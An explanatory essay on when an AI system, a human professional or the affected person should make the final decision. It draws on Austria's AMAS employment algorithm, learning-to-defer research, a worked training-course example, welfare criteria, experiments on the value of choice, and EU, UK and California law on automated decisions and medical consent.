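# When an AI system should decide, defer to a human overseer, or let the affected person choose

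## The three possible deciders and a worked example

Public agencies, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict whether a jobseeker will find work, whether a mole is cancerous, or whether a defendant will return for trial. The AI system can then act on its own prediction, a professional can decide what to do, or the person concerned can choose. An organisation can use the same decider for everyone, or it can choose one for each kind of case, based on evidence about which decider gets better results in such cases. Researchers in machine learning and economics have developed methods for making that choice.

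### A training place in Austria

In Austria, the public employment service (AMS) decides whether an unemployed person gets a place on an expensive course for skilled workers. In 2016 it began work on a tool called the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS). According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later ruling on the tool, AMAS used nine categories of data, including age, gender, education, health, care responsibilities, career history and the regional labour market. From these it calculated the probability that a jobseeker would return to work, and sorted people into three groups with high, medium and low prospects.

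The AMS planned to spend the most on the middle group. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) explains that the AMS reasoned that people in the top group would probably find work unaided and that people in the bottom group had little chance even with support. The bottom group kept access to 90 to 95% of support measures, but not to the expensive specialised training. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, advisers could still move a person out of a group, and they kept the final say on matters such as the skilled-worker course.

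The AMS never rolled out AMAS nationwide. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, and the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had built. The AMS won its case in court in September 2025, but by then its head did not want to revive AMAS, a set of regression calculations that one would now probably replace with AI.

AMAS, the advisers or the jobseekers could have made the final decision on that course. AMAS could have admitted everyone in the middle group automatically, which would have been cheap and consistent. The advisers knew things that AMAS did not record. They were trained to look for motivation, housing problems, debts and the details of a person's qualifications, which AMAS reduced to a three-point scale from compulsory schooling to a high-school diploma. The jobseekers presumably knew most of this about themselves, and perhaps also whether they would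 attend the course regularly.

### Terms

The *decider* is whoever makes the final decision in a case. The three possible deciders are the *AI system*, the *human overseer* (a professional such as a caseworker, doctor or judge who can decide in its place), and the *affected person*, whose life the decision changes. An *assignment rule* uses the recorded data about a case to determine which of them decides it. *Deferral* means the AI system passes a case to another decider instead of deciding it.

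A *case type* is the set of all cases that look the same in the recorded data. An assignment rule has to treat these cases alike because it can't distinguish them. *Private information* is any fact relevant to the outcome that a human decider knows but the model's data don't include. If the data don't record a jobseeker's debts, an adviser's knowledge of them is private information, even if other people also know about them.

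The choice of decider can improve results only because some deciders have private information. A rule that works from recorded data cannot pick out the people within a case type who would benefit from a course, but it can hand the whole type to someone who can, at least some of the time.

### Deciding and advising

The AMS designed AMAS to give advice in the form of a score, with an adviser deciding every case. An assignment rule instead gives each case to one decider, whose decision is final.

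The two arrangements can produce different results from the same model and the same staff. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, cite earlier studies in which people who received an AI system's second opinion relied on it too much when it was wrong. Such pairings rarely outperformed either the human or the AI system working alone. They take this as a reason to build systems in which either the classifier or the human makes the prediction. Their summary rests on a handful of studies from 2021 and 2022, so it supports a concern about advice more than a general law. An organisation that wants to compare deciders also needs to know how well its advisers do without the model's score, and their record no longer shows this if they see the score before they decide.

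Advice can also count as a decision. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered whether AMAS made automated decisions of the kind that European data protection law restricts. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, that if a bank will most likely refuse a loan because of a low score, the score itself counts as the decision. The Austrian court followed that reasoning. As Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco recount, neither the advisers' formal authority to make the final decision nor the instructions telling them to question the AMAS score prevented the score from being the decision.

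The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the advisers, not AMAS, had made the decisions. They interviewed each jobseeker before settling on an assessment. They could correct the score, and AMAS could not overwrite their corrections. Local offices watched for advisers who routinely accepted its output. In PPC Land's translation, the court described the advisers as "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, also records that advisers kept full authority to decide.

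The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without much thought. The court saw no sign of this at the AMS, given the guidelines and controls. The court may well be right, but guidelines are weak evidence of how advisers behave. The share of scores that advisers changed, and how often the changes were improvements, would be much better evidence of who was deciding.

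The jobseekers had some influence over the decision but did not make it. Advisers had to explain their assessment and record any disagreement with it, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

### Two lines of research

The methods for assigning decisions come from two separate literatures. The first began in pattern recognition, where Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rule for a classifier that may decline to classify, and related its rate of refusals to its rate of errors. Later work in this tradition charges a fixed penalty for each refusal, which treats whoever takes over the refused cases as equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption. In their approach, called learning to defer, the model passes on a case only where the human, who may have information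 that the model lacks, is likely to do better. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. The second literature is in economics and concerns a planner who chooses treatments for a population. Manski (1998), in *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data*, shows that a planner who cannot distinguish people with the same recorded characteristics does best to give each such group the treatment with the highest mean outcome. The alternative is to let individuals choose for themselves, and Manski does not think that either approach is better in general. In a later book, *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), he urges skepticism of sweeping claims that people decide better than planners because they know more, but adds that this skepticism does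 not support planning, since the merits depend on the particular choice. Ito, in *Leveraging Self-selection and Machine-learning Methods to Achieve Optimal Policy Assignment*, quotes the passage and describes an experiment with electricity rebates that divided households among compulsory participation, exclusion and free choice.

### The worked example

In this invented example, the treatment is a training course run by an employment service. The course is worth +10 to a person it suits and −6 to anyone else, who loses months of job search for no benefit. Not taking it is worth 0. The recorded data divide people into three equally common case types, A, B and C. The course suits half of the people in A, half in B and 90% in C, but nobody can tell from the data which people those are.

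The model can use only the case type. If the course suits a share *p* of a type, admitting everyone of that type yields 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) per person, which is positive when *p* exceeds 37.5%. The share is above 37.5% in all three types, so the model admits everyone.

After interviewing people, the caseworker admits 80% of those the course suits and 30% of the rest. Her time costs 0.5 per case, whether or not she admits the person.

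In type A, people who choose for themselves take the course 90% of the time if it suits them and 50% of the time if it does not. The effort of choosing counts as a loss of 0.1. In type B, the course comes with a stipend, and the example sets the two rates at 50% and 70% instead. Enrolment in type B is therefore evidence that the course does not suit the person. The course suits 64% of the people in type A who take it but only 42% of those in type B, which is worse than admitting people by lot.

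One formula covers all three deciders. If a decider puts a share *s* of the suited and a share *u* of the unsuited on the course, at a cost of *c* per case, then

value per case = 10 × *p* × *s* − 6 × (1 − *p*) × *u* − *c*.

For type A, picture 100 people, of whom the course suits 50.

- The model admits all 100. The 50 suited people gain 500 and the 50 others lose 300, which leaves 200, or 2.0 per case.
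- The caseworker admits 40 suited people, who gain 400, and 15 others, who lose 90. That makes 310. Her time costs 50, which leaves 260, or 2.6 per case.
- Left to choose, 45 suited people enrol and gain 450, and 25 others enrol and lose 150. That makes 300. Choosing costs 10, which leaves 290, or 2.9 per case.

A decider who always knew whom the course suited and worked for free would reach 5.0. The same calculation for the other types gives this table.

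| Case type | Share the course suits | Model | Caseworker | Person | Best decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | Person |
| B | 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | Caseworker |
| C | 90% | 8.4 | 6.52 | 7.7 | Model |
| Average over all cases | | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.63 | 4.63, with the best decider for each type |

If one decider has to handle everything, it should be the model, even though the model is the best choice for only one of the three types. Assigning type A to the person, type B to the caseworker and type C to the model raises the average from 4.13 to 4.63, or about 12%.

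The reasons differ from row to row. In type A the caseworker sorts people slightly better than the jobseekers do, reaching 3.1 before costs against their 3.0. The jobseekers rank higher only because her time is expensive, so a cheap enough interview would reverse the ranking. In type C the course suits 90 of every 100 people. The caseworker turns away 18 of those 90, which forgoes 180, and spares 7 of the 10 unsuited people a combined loss of 42. She still knows more than the model about each person, but with so few unsuited people to find, her mistakes lose more than her knowledge gains.

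The gain also depends on what the records contain. Suppose they did not show who would receive the stipend, so that A and B formed a single type. Free choice would then be worth 1.6 on average across that type, the caseworker would be the best decider for everyone in it, and the overall average would fall to 4.53. Manski proves more generally that a planner who assigns treatments and knows their mean outcomes never does worse, and may do better, when the records include more characteristics to divide people by.

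The condition in that result matters because a planner who does not know the mean outcomes may use the finer division to make a worse choice, as Manski also shows. In the example, an organisation that confused A with B, and so let the caseworker decide in A and people choose in B, would average 3.77 and would have done better to leave everything to the model. The rates in the table are assumed to be known, but a real employment service would have to estimate them, often from records of past decisions that contain little evidence of what would have happened under a different decider.

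The scores of +10 and −6 in the table are also assumptions, and they leave out the stipend. A type B person who enrols for the money and learns nothing counts as a loss of 6, even though they may be happy with that outcome.

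## Choosing the measure of a good outcome

Nobody can tell from the employment service's records alone whether that person's enrolment was a loss of 6 or a small success. Someone has to choose how to score outcomes before anyone can say which decider is best. People who agree completely about what each decider would do, and what would happen next, can still disagree about who should decide if they score outcomes differently.

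### The welfare criterion

The *welfare criterion* is the measure by which an organisation scores outcomes and sums them over people. Most research on treatment choice uses a utilitarian one, which takes the average over everyone and counts a gain of 1 equally whoever receives it. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, the full paper on the electricity-rebate experiment that Ito describes, build the average from each person's *welfare contribution*, which depends on how the person responds to an arrangement and what the arrangement costs. For the three deciders, the criterion is

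*W* = average over all people *i* of *Y*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the decider that the assignment rule gives to person *i*, and *Y*ᵢ(*d*) is that person's welfare contribution if *d* decides. With no limit on how many cases each decider can take, picking the best decider for each case type, as in the worked example, maximises this average.

The zero point of the measure can be chosen for convenience. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (Ye, 2026) measures welfare relative to treating nobody, as the worked example does, and notes that this doesn't change which assignment is best.

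Averaging is a substantive choice, though, because it doesn't account for how many people gain and how many lose. The numbers for 100 people in type A are as follows.

| Decider | People the course helps | People the course harms | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Caseworker | 40 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Person | 45 | 25 | 2.9 |

A service that wanted to help as many people as possible would let the model decide, while one that cared most about avoiding harm would prefer the caseworker. Letting people choose for themselves is the best option only when judged by the average outcome.

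### The price of each error

A decider can err by putting an unsuited person on the course or by keeping a suited person off it. The scores of −6 and +10 determine how much these errors count, and they are easy to dispute. Losing months of job search may be a nuisance to a 25-year-old but end a 58-year-old's career.

If the service revises the harm to −12, the model should admit a type only if the course suits more than 54.5% of its members. It therefore turns away everyone in type A and scores 0. The caseworker scores 4 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.7 and free choice scores 4.5 − 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. The caseworker should now decide for type A instead of the person, because the caseworker puts fewer people on a course that doesn't suit them. The model should still decide for type C, where it leads with 7.8.

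The service doesn't need an exact figure for the harm. It only needs to know which of these ranges the figure falls in.

| Harm to an unsuited person | Best decider in type A |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | Model, which admits everyone |
| 2.4 to 9 | Person |
| 9 to about 23 | Caseworker |
| Above about 23 | Model, which admits nobody |

These figures assume that jobseekers make the same choices as before, which is reasonable if only the service's opinion of the harm has changed. If the course itself became more harmful and people knew it, fewer unsuited people would presumably enrol, and free choice would lead to better outcomes than the table shows.

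The decider's time must be valued in the same units. With the harm back at −6, the caseworker beats free choice in type A only if her interview counts as a loss of less than 0.2 instead of 0.5. That number could be based on her hourly wage. If she has a fixed number of hours, though, the loss is whatever the next jobseeker would have gained from her attention, which could be worth a lot more than her wage.

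### Weights for worse-off people

A utilitarian average counts a gain to a jobseeker with heavy debts the same as an equal gain to one with savings. An organisation that objects to this can give each person an *equity weight*, so that a gain of 1 to someone worse off counts as 2 or 3.

If the records already show who is worse off, such weights can affect the ranking of deciders only when some costs fall on other people. Without such costs, giving everyone in type A a weight of 3 triples every decider's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if taxpayers pay for the caseworker's time, her cost stays at 0.5 while the jobseekers' gains triple. She then scores 3 × 3.1 − 0.5 = 8.8, against 3 × 2.9 = 8.7 for free choice. Any weight above 2.5 makes her the best decider.

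Weights matter more when one decider must handle every case. In the original example, that decider was the model. If people in types A and B count double, one case of each type adds up to 16.92 for the caseworker and 16.4 for the model, even when her time in A and B also counts double. Weights also matter when a case type doesn't separate the worse-off from everyone else. If the unsuited people in type A are mostly those in debt, doubling their weight has almost the same effect as doubling the harm, and the case goes to the caseworker.

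Other criteria abandon the simple average. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, including rules that maximise the average outcome of the worst-off group and rules based on the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The paper's own method keeps the average but requires the assigned treatment to be statistically independent of attributes such as gender. In its illustration, women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses, so maximising average employment would mean assigning courses entirely by gender. An agency might refuse to do this even though it gets the most people into work.

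Bearth and colleagues tried their method on Swiss records of unemployed people and training programmes. Making assignments independent of sensitive attributes lowered average employment chances only slightly, though some types of jobseeker gained and others lost, mainly among those with weaker ties to the labour market. Because they were assigning programmes, their result doesn't show that fairness would reduce average outcomes as little when assigning deciders. The equivalent requirement there would be that women get to choose for themselves as often as men do.

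### The planner's target or the person's preference

Earnings, employment and survival are popular measures because agencies and hospitals already record them, but they may not reflect what the person wants. Ida and colleagues state that a welfare contribution need not match the person's own utility. For example, a household may sensibly join a rebate programme for the money, but its participation is bad for the planner if it saves too little electricity to cover the cost of including it.

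The stipend in type B raises the same problem. Suppose it is worth 4 to everyone who takes the course, and the service counts it as a benefit. The model then scores 6.0, the caseworker 4.8 and free choice 2.7, so the model replaces the caseworker as the best option for type B. But taxpayers pay for the stipend. If the service also counts their loss of 4, the two amounts cancel and the scores are the same as before. A service that wants to respect jobseekers' preferences still has to count the cost to taxpayers.

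In medicine, the doctor often knows the odds better, while the patient knows which outcome she prefers. A hypothetical operation succeeds in 60% of cases and otherwise leaves the patient with a stiff hand. If success is worth +10 and failure −6, the operation is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, and the doctor recommends it. For a violinist, failure might be −30, which makes the operation worth −6, so the recommendation is a mistake even though the doctor has the odds right.

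The doctor or the violinist could decide well with the other's information. The doctor can state a percentage in one sentence, but the violinist may struggle to convey how much worse a stiff hand is for her, which is a reason to let her decide. The criterion also determines what counts as private information. If the hospital scores every failure at −6, what she knows about her own life has no effect on the score, and refusing the operation will look like an error.

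Defining a good outcome as whatever the person chooses would be just as wrong. Letting the person choose would then always come out best, apart from the effort of choosing, and no evidence could count against it. To allow for mistakes, an organisation needs a measure that is independent of the decision, such as whether people who took the course would take it again a year later. Deciders who pursue their own ends are a separate problem.

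### Whether people value deciding for its own sake

The example subtracts 0.1 from the score for the effort of choosing, but some people might gladly give something up to be able to choose. People usually want to decide because they expect a better result, and the score already includes the result, so the value they place on choosing itself is hard to measure.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a laboratory method for separating the value people place on a decision right itself from the value of its results. Participants kept or gave up the right to set the effort in a project that affected other people's payoffs as well as their own. The experiment showed that decision rights have value beyond the results they bring. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023), the source of this account, adds that the experiment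 did not isolate a preference for autonomy over one's own affairs.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) came closer to that. Participants stated how likely they thought they and a partner each were to answer a quiz question correctly, then chose which of the two to bet on. Given those beliefs, people interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. Participants did so in 64.9%, and on average gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. An earlier version of the paper compared participants with people who maximise their payoff and have accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained part of the difference, and 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

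Freundt and colleagues measured how much people value making a choice themselves, separately from the result they expect. Each of their 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries, one fixed and one with a top prize that changed each time. The researchers used these choices to estimate the prize at which the person would find the two lotteries equally good. They then offered that pair and measured how much the person would pay to pick one rather than have somebody else pick, which should be nothing for someone who cared only about the payoff.

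On average, choosing accounted for 5.2% of the expected utility from the decision. Participants varied widely, with 53.8% willing to pay to choose, 19.1% indifferent and 27.1% willing to pay to avoid choosing. Estimation error does not seem to explain the average, because the figure was 5.3% among the half of participants whose choices were highly consistent. Age and income were poor predictors of who valued choice, so an assignment rule based on such records would often fail to identify these people.

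The average payment fell by half when a coin toss replaced the other person. People apparently mind more when someone else takes over their decision than when chance does. These experiments don't show whether people would react to an AI system more as they do to a person or as they do to a coin toss.

With the harm at −12, the caseworker scores 0.3 higher than free choice in type A, so the case goes back to the jobseeker if choosing is itself worth more than 0.3. Adding 5.2% to the jobseeker's score of 1.4 raises it by 0.07, and adding 15% raises it by 0.21, so on this estimate the caseworker keeps the case. The estimate is rough, because a percentage of the score depends on where zero is set on the scale, and small bets in an experiment are a poor guide to how people feel about their careers.

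### Trials that randomise choice

Choosing might also make a treatment work better, perhaps because people try harder at something they picked. An ordinary randomised trial can't detect this, since nobody in it chooses. In a *doubly randomised preference trial*, researchers randomly select some participants to choose their own treatment, then randomly assign treatments to everyone else.

Chen and Wang (2023), in *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, explain how to separate the effects. They write the expected outcome of a person who receives treatment *i* and prefers treatment *j* as

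μ + τᵢ + νⱼ + πᵢⱼ,

where μ is a common baseline, τ is the effect of the treatment, ν reflects the kind of person who prefers *j*, and π is the extra effect of the match between the two.

A trial by Brenes and colleagues with 500 anxious older adults shows how to calculate the *preference effect*. Among people randomly assigned a treatment, scores on a worry scale improved by 8.8 points with cognitive behavioural therapy and 7.2 with yoga. Among those who chose, scores improved by 9.1 and 8.4 points, or 0.3 and 1.2 more. But roughly half the people in each randomly assigned group had received the treatment they would have chosen anyway. The differences therefore come from the other half, and dividing them by one half gives 0.6 and 2.4 points. The preference effect is the average of these, about 1.5 points, which is nearly as large as the 1.6 points by which therapy beat yoga.

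In the six mental-health trials that Chen and Wang found, the size of this effect ranged from almost nothing to 0.57 standard deviations. The trials' results were more consistent for dropout, which averaged 18.3% among people with a choice and 28.7% among the rest.

One of the six, *Doubly Randomized Preference Trial of Prolonged Exposure Versus Sertraline* (Zoellner and colleagues, 2018), allows a closer look at the act of choosing. The researchers treated 200 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with either an antidepressant or a therapy in which patients repeatedly recount the trauma. All the patients watched videos about both treatments and stated a preference. The researchers then drew lots to decide which patients could choose their treatment; 97 could and 103 could not. After ten weeks, about one more patient in every six was free of the diagnosis in the group that had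 a choice. The researchers took this as a sign that simply giving patients a choice matters.

The trial's figures suggest a simpler explanation, that patients who chose did better almost entirely because they got the treatment they preferred. All of them got it, compared with only about half of the patients who were assigned a treatment at random. The published counts imply that about 71% of the patients who chose lost their diagnosis, as did about 69% of those randomly assigned the treatment they preferred and 41% of those assigned the other one. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of choosing, and even getting the preferred treatment made no significant difference on the trial's main measure, the severity of symptoms as rated by an interviewer. Still, patients might have done about as well if, instead of letting them choose, a doctor had asked which treatment they preferred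 and prescribed it.

### Whether to count the value of choice

The measured outcome may already include some of the value of choosing. Suppose suited jobseekers who pick the course themselves work harder and gain 11 from it instead of 10. With the harm at −12, free choice in type A scores 1.85, more than the caseworker's 1.7. A service that measured outcomes among people who really had a choice would already have the 1.85 in its data, so adding a bonus because people are more motivated when they choose would count the motivation twice. A bonus based on how much people say they want to decide has the same problem, since many of them want to because they expect a better result, and some of them are overconfident.

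The risk of double counting is a reason to measure the value of choice carefully, not to set it at zero. Freundt and colleagues made the available results equally good before asking people to pay to choose, so the amount people paid should reflect value that isn't already in the outcome score. This answers most of the objection, but it assumes that what people pay to choose is a good measure of how much choosing benefits them. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky question that assumption in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024). Choosing can itself cause guilt, pride or anxiety, and preferences can depend on the options on offer. They argue that even people's choices between sets of options then mismeasure welfare, so they combine choices with people's reports of how they feel.

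People also disagree about why choice matters, and experiments on willingness to pay will not settle this. If choice matters because people enjoy it, the 27% who would pay to avoid choosing are better off when someone else decides. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum hold that freedom to choose is itself part of a good life, in addition to the results it brings, which suggests that a reluctant chooser may lose something by handing the decision over. Others treat autonomy as a right, like the right to a human decision, and would not weigh it against other benefits.

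An organisation can at least keep the two quantities apart by reporting 1.7 for the caseworker and 1.4 for the jobseeker, with no bonus in either figure. Anyone who wants the jobseeker to decide in type A then has to argue that choosing is worth more than 0.3, and others can judge whether that is plausible.

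## Checking who is allowed to decide

In some cases, the law rules out someone as the decision-maker before anyone compares results. A surgeon cannot operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if every colleague expects the operation to help. No court weighs the patient's wish to decide against the expected benefit.

An organisation should work out who may decide before it works out who decides best. For each case type *x*, let *D*(*x*) be the set of deciders permitted by the law and by any moral claims the organisation accepts. The assignment rule then picks the best decider in *D*(*x*). Some laws exclude the AI system from this set. Others leave it in but let the affected person demand a human decider, so the final decider depends on whether the person does so.

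### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union had its first chance to interpret the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case on credit scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It held that Article 22, though worded as a right, is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

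An AI system may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. An automated decision may use sensitive data such as health records, which AMAS used, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Consent is a weak basis for a public employment service, because a jobseeker who fears losing benefits can hardly give it freely.

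The judges had a practical reason for treating a score as a decision. The woman who brought the case had asked how SCHUFA calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and added that its clients made the actual decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

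The Court did not say how often a human must disagree with a score for the decision to count as her own. A high rate of agreement may only mean that the score is good, so it is more useful to compare her decisions with those she makes without the score. In the worked example, the caseworker admits 75% of people in type C when she decides without the model. If she admitted 99% of them after seeing its recommendation, the model would be making most of her decisions.

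An assignment rule is also automated, and it lets people in type A choose for themselves while denying that choice to people in type B. It is unsettled whether this is itself a decision with a significant effect, but the Court's broad reading would give a type B jobseeker a basis for arguing that it is.

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the package the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then dropped that change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed on their position in October 2026, before the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing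 text applies until the two reach a deal.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used in recruitment, in credit scoring and in deciding who gets vocational training or essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to make or confirm each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Neither article lets the affected person demand a different decision-maker.

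The EU has also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records that the Council approved the change on 29 June 2026. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

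### Britain and California

After Brexit, Britain kept the EU's general restriction on automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed that default. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* explains that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in UK law. An organisation may now generally leave significant decisions to an AI system if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if no human had a meaningful part in it.

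From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to let people opt out when technology replaces human judgement in important decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, and there are further exceptions for hiring and admissions. A human counts as the decider only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other information, and have the power to change the result.

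California also passed a law against firing people by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The version he signed on 30 September 2026 covers only discipline and dismissal. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the output, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files, and can't use the output if the human can't corroborate it. The statute doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review expects litigation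 to test the term (*California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026).

SB 947 prevents an AI system from firing a worker by itself, but doesn't stop it from deciding that a worker should stay. Under a similar rule, an employment service would need a caseworker to turn someone away but not to admit them. In the worked example, this rule would add no work for caseworkers, since the model never turns anyone away.

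Here is what each law would mean if the model decided who in type C gets a training place.

| Law | Could the model decide alone? | What could the jobseeker demand? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a law with safeguards authorises it, or with valid explicit consent | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Now |
| EU AI Act | This law doesn't forbid it, if staff can override the model | An explanation of a harmful decision | December 2027 |
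| UK rules | Yes, with limits on health and other sensitive data | Human intervention | Now |
| California privacy regulations, if a private college ran the course | Yes | An opt-out or a human appeal, unless the admissions exception applies | January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Yes, because a training place is not a disciplinary matter | Nothing | July 2027 |

### The moral case for a human decision

These laws mostly protect people from mistakes they couldn't otherwise discover or correct. Some philosophers want a human to decide even if the AI system makes no mistakes. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a decision by an AI system can be an injustice even when human experts agree that it is right. She holds that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. She draws on the philosopher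 Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the regard we owe anyone simply because they are a person. People are responsible for one another, and in her view they give up some of that responsibility when they hand such decisions to a machine. This concern goes deeper than having someone to blame for errors.

This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would still apply if models became more accurate. But it covers only some decisions, such as a judge's decision whether to detain a defendant before trial. It probably doesn't cover a caseworker allocating training places, even if the course matters a lot to the people who want it.

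In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a human decide instead of a machine. He considers four possible justifications: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, their claim to individual treatment, and harmful side effects on others. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

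Huq's argument is strongest against people who want a human to decide because they expect a better or fairer result. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants who would have returned for trial, a judge wrongly detains 12 and a model wrongly detains 8. A right to a human decision would then mean wrongly jailing four more people out of every 100, and respect for their dignity seems an odd justification for that. Susienka could reply that people shouldn't stop taking responsibility for those being judged just because a model makes fewer errors.

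A human may not need to decide each case to take that responsibility. Legislators who set a mandatory sentence are responsible for its consequences even though they never meet the defendants. Officials who adopt a model knowing its error rate could be responsible for its decisions in the same way. One objection is that nobody would then have looked at the particular defendant. Having a human decide makes individual attention possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the objection applies equally to a magistrate who spends two minutes on each case and follows a schedule.

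A right to a human decision also gives power to the person who makes it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm to pursue a social goal, such as lower unemployment, while advisers make the final decision on each jobseeker. If advisers can change any recommendation, the leaders no longer control whether the service meets its goal. Even if advisers can change only a small fraction, leaders who ignore this may choose the wrong algorithm. Whether advisers' changes tend to improve decisions is a separate empirical question.

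A weaker version of the right avoids some of these problems by letting people waive it. The defendant could choose between the judge and the model, knowing how often each is wrong. That would be enough if the right exists to protect the defendant. But Susienka's argument suggests that the responsibility belongs to the whole community, in which case a defendant can't release other people from a duty they owe to one another.

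### Consent to medical treatment

The case for letting the affected person decide is clearest in medicine, because the treatment happens to the patient's own body and she has to live with the result. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors in England and Wales must assume that an adult patient is able to decide unless it is shown that she isn't, and an unwise choice alone doesn't show that. A patient who is able to decide can refuse treatment for a bad reason or no reason, even if she will die without it.

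Consent means little if the patient doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because she believed most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find significant. A patient who knows the odds can weigh them for herself, as the violinist would.

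The right to consent lets a patient refuse an operation, but it doesn't let her make a surgeon perform one the surgeon considers inappropriate, so treatment goes ahead only if both agree. An AI system may inform either of them. California's AB 1979 now bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026).

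### When the person cannot choose

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone with dementia may be unable to decide about heart surgery but able to refuse a flu jab.

When a patient is unconscious, doctors in England and Wales must first follow any valid advance refusal of treatment that covers the situation. If she appointed an attorney for health decisions, the attorney decides. Otherwise the doctors act in her best interests, considering her known wishes and values and consulting the people close to her. In the United States, a surrogate, often a relative, usually tries to make the choice the patient would have made.

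Children gradually gain the right to consent. Under the House of Lords' ruling in *Gillick* (1985), a child under 16 can consent to treatment in England if she understands it well enough. Her refusal carries less weight, because a court can still order treatment she needs to survive. Under a simpler rule in the GDPR's preamble, automated decisions should not concern a child.

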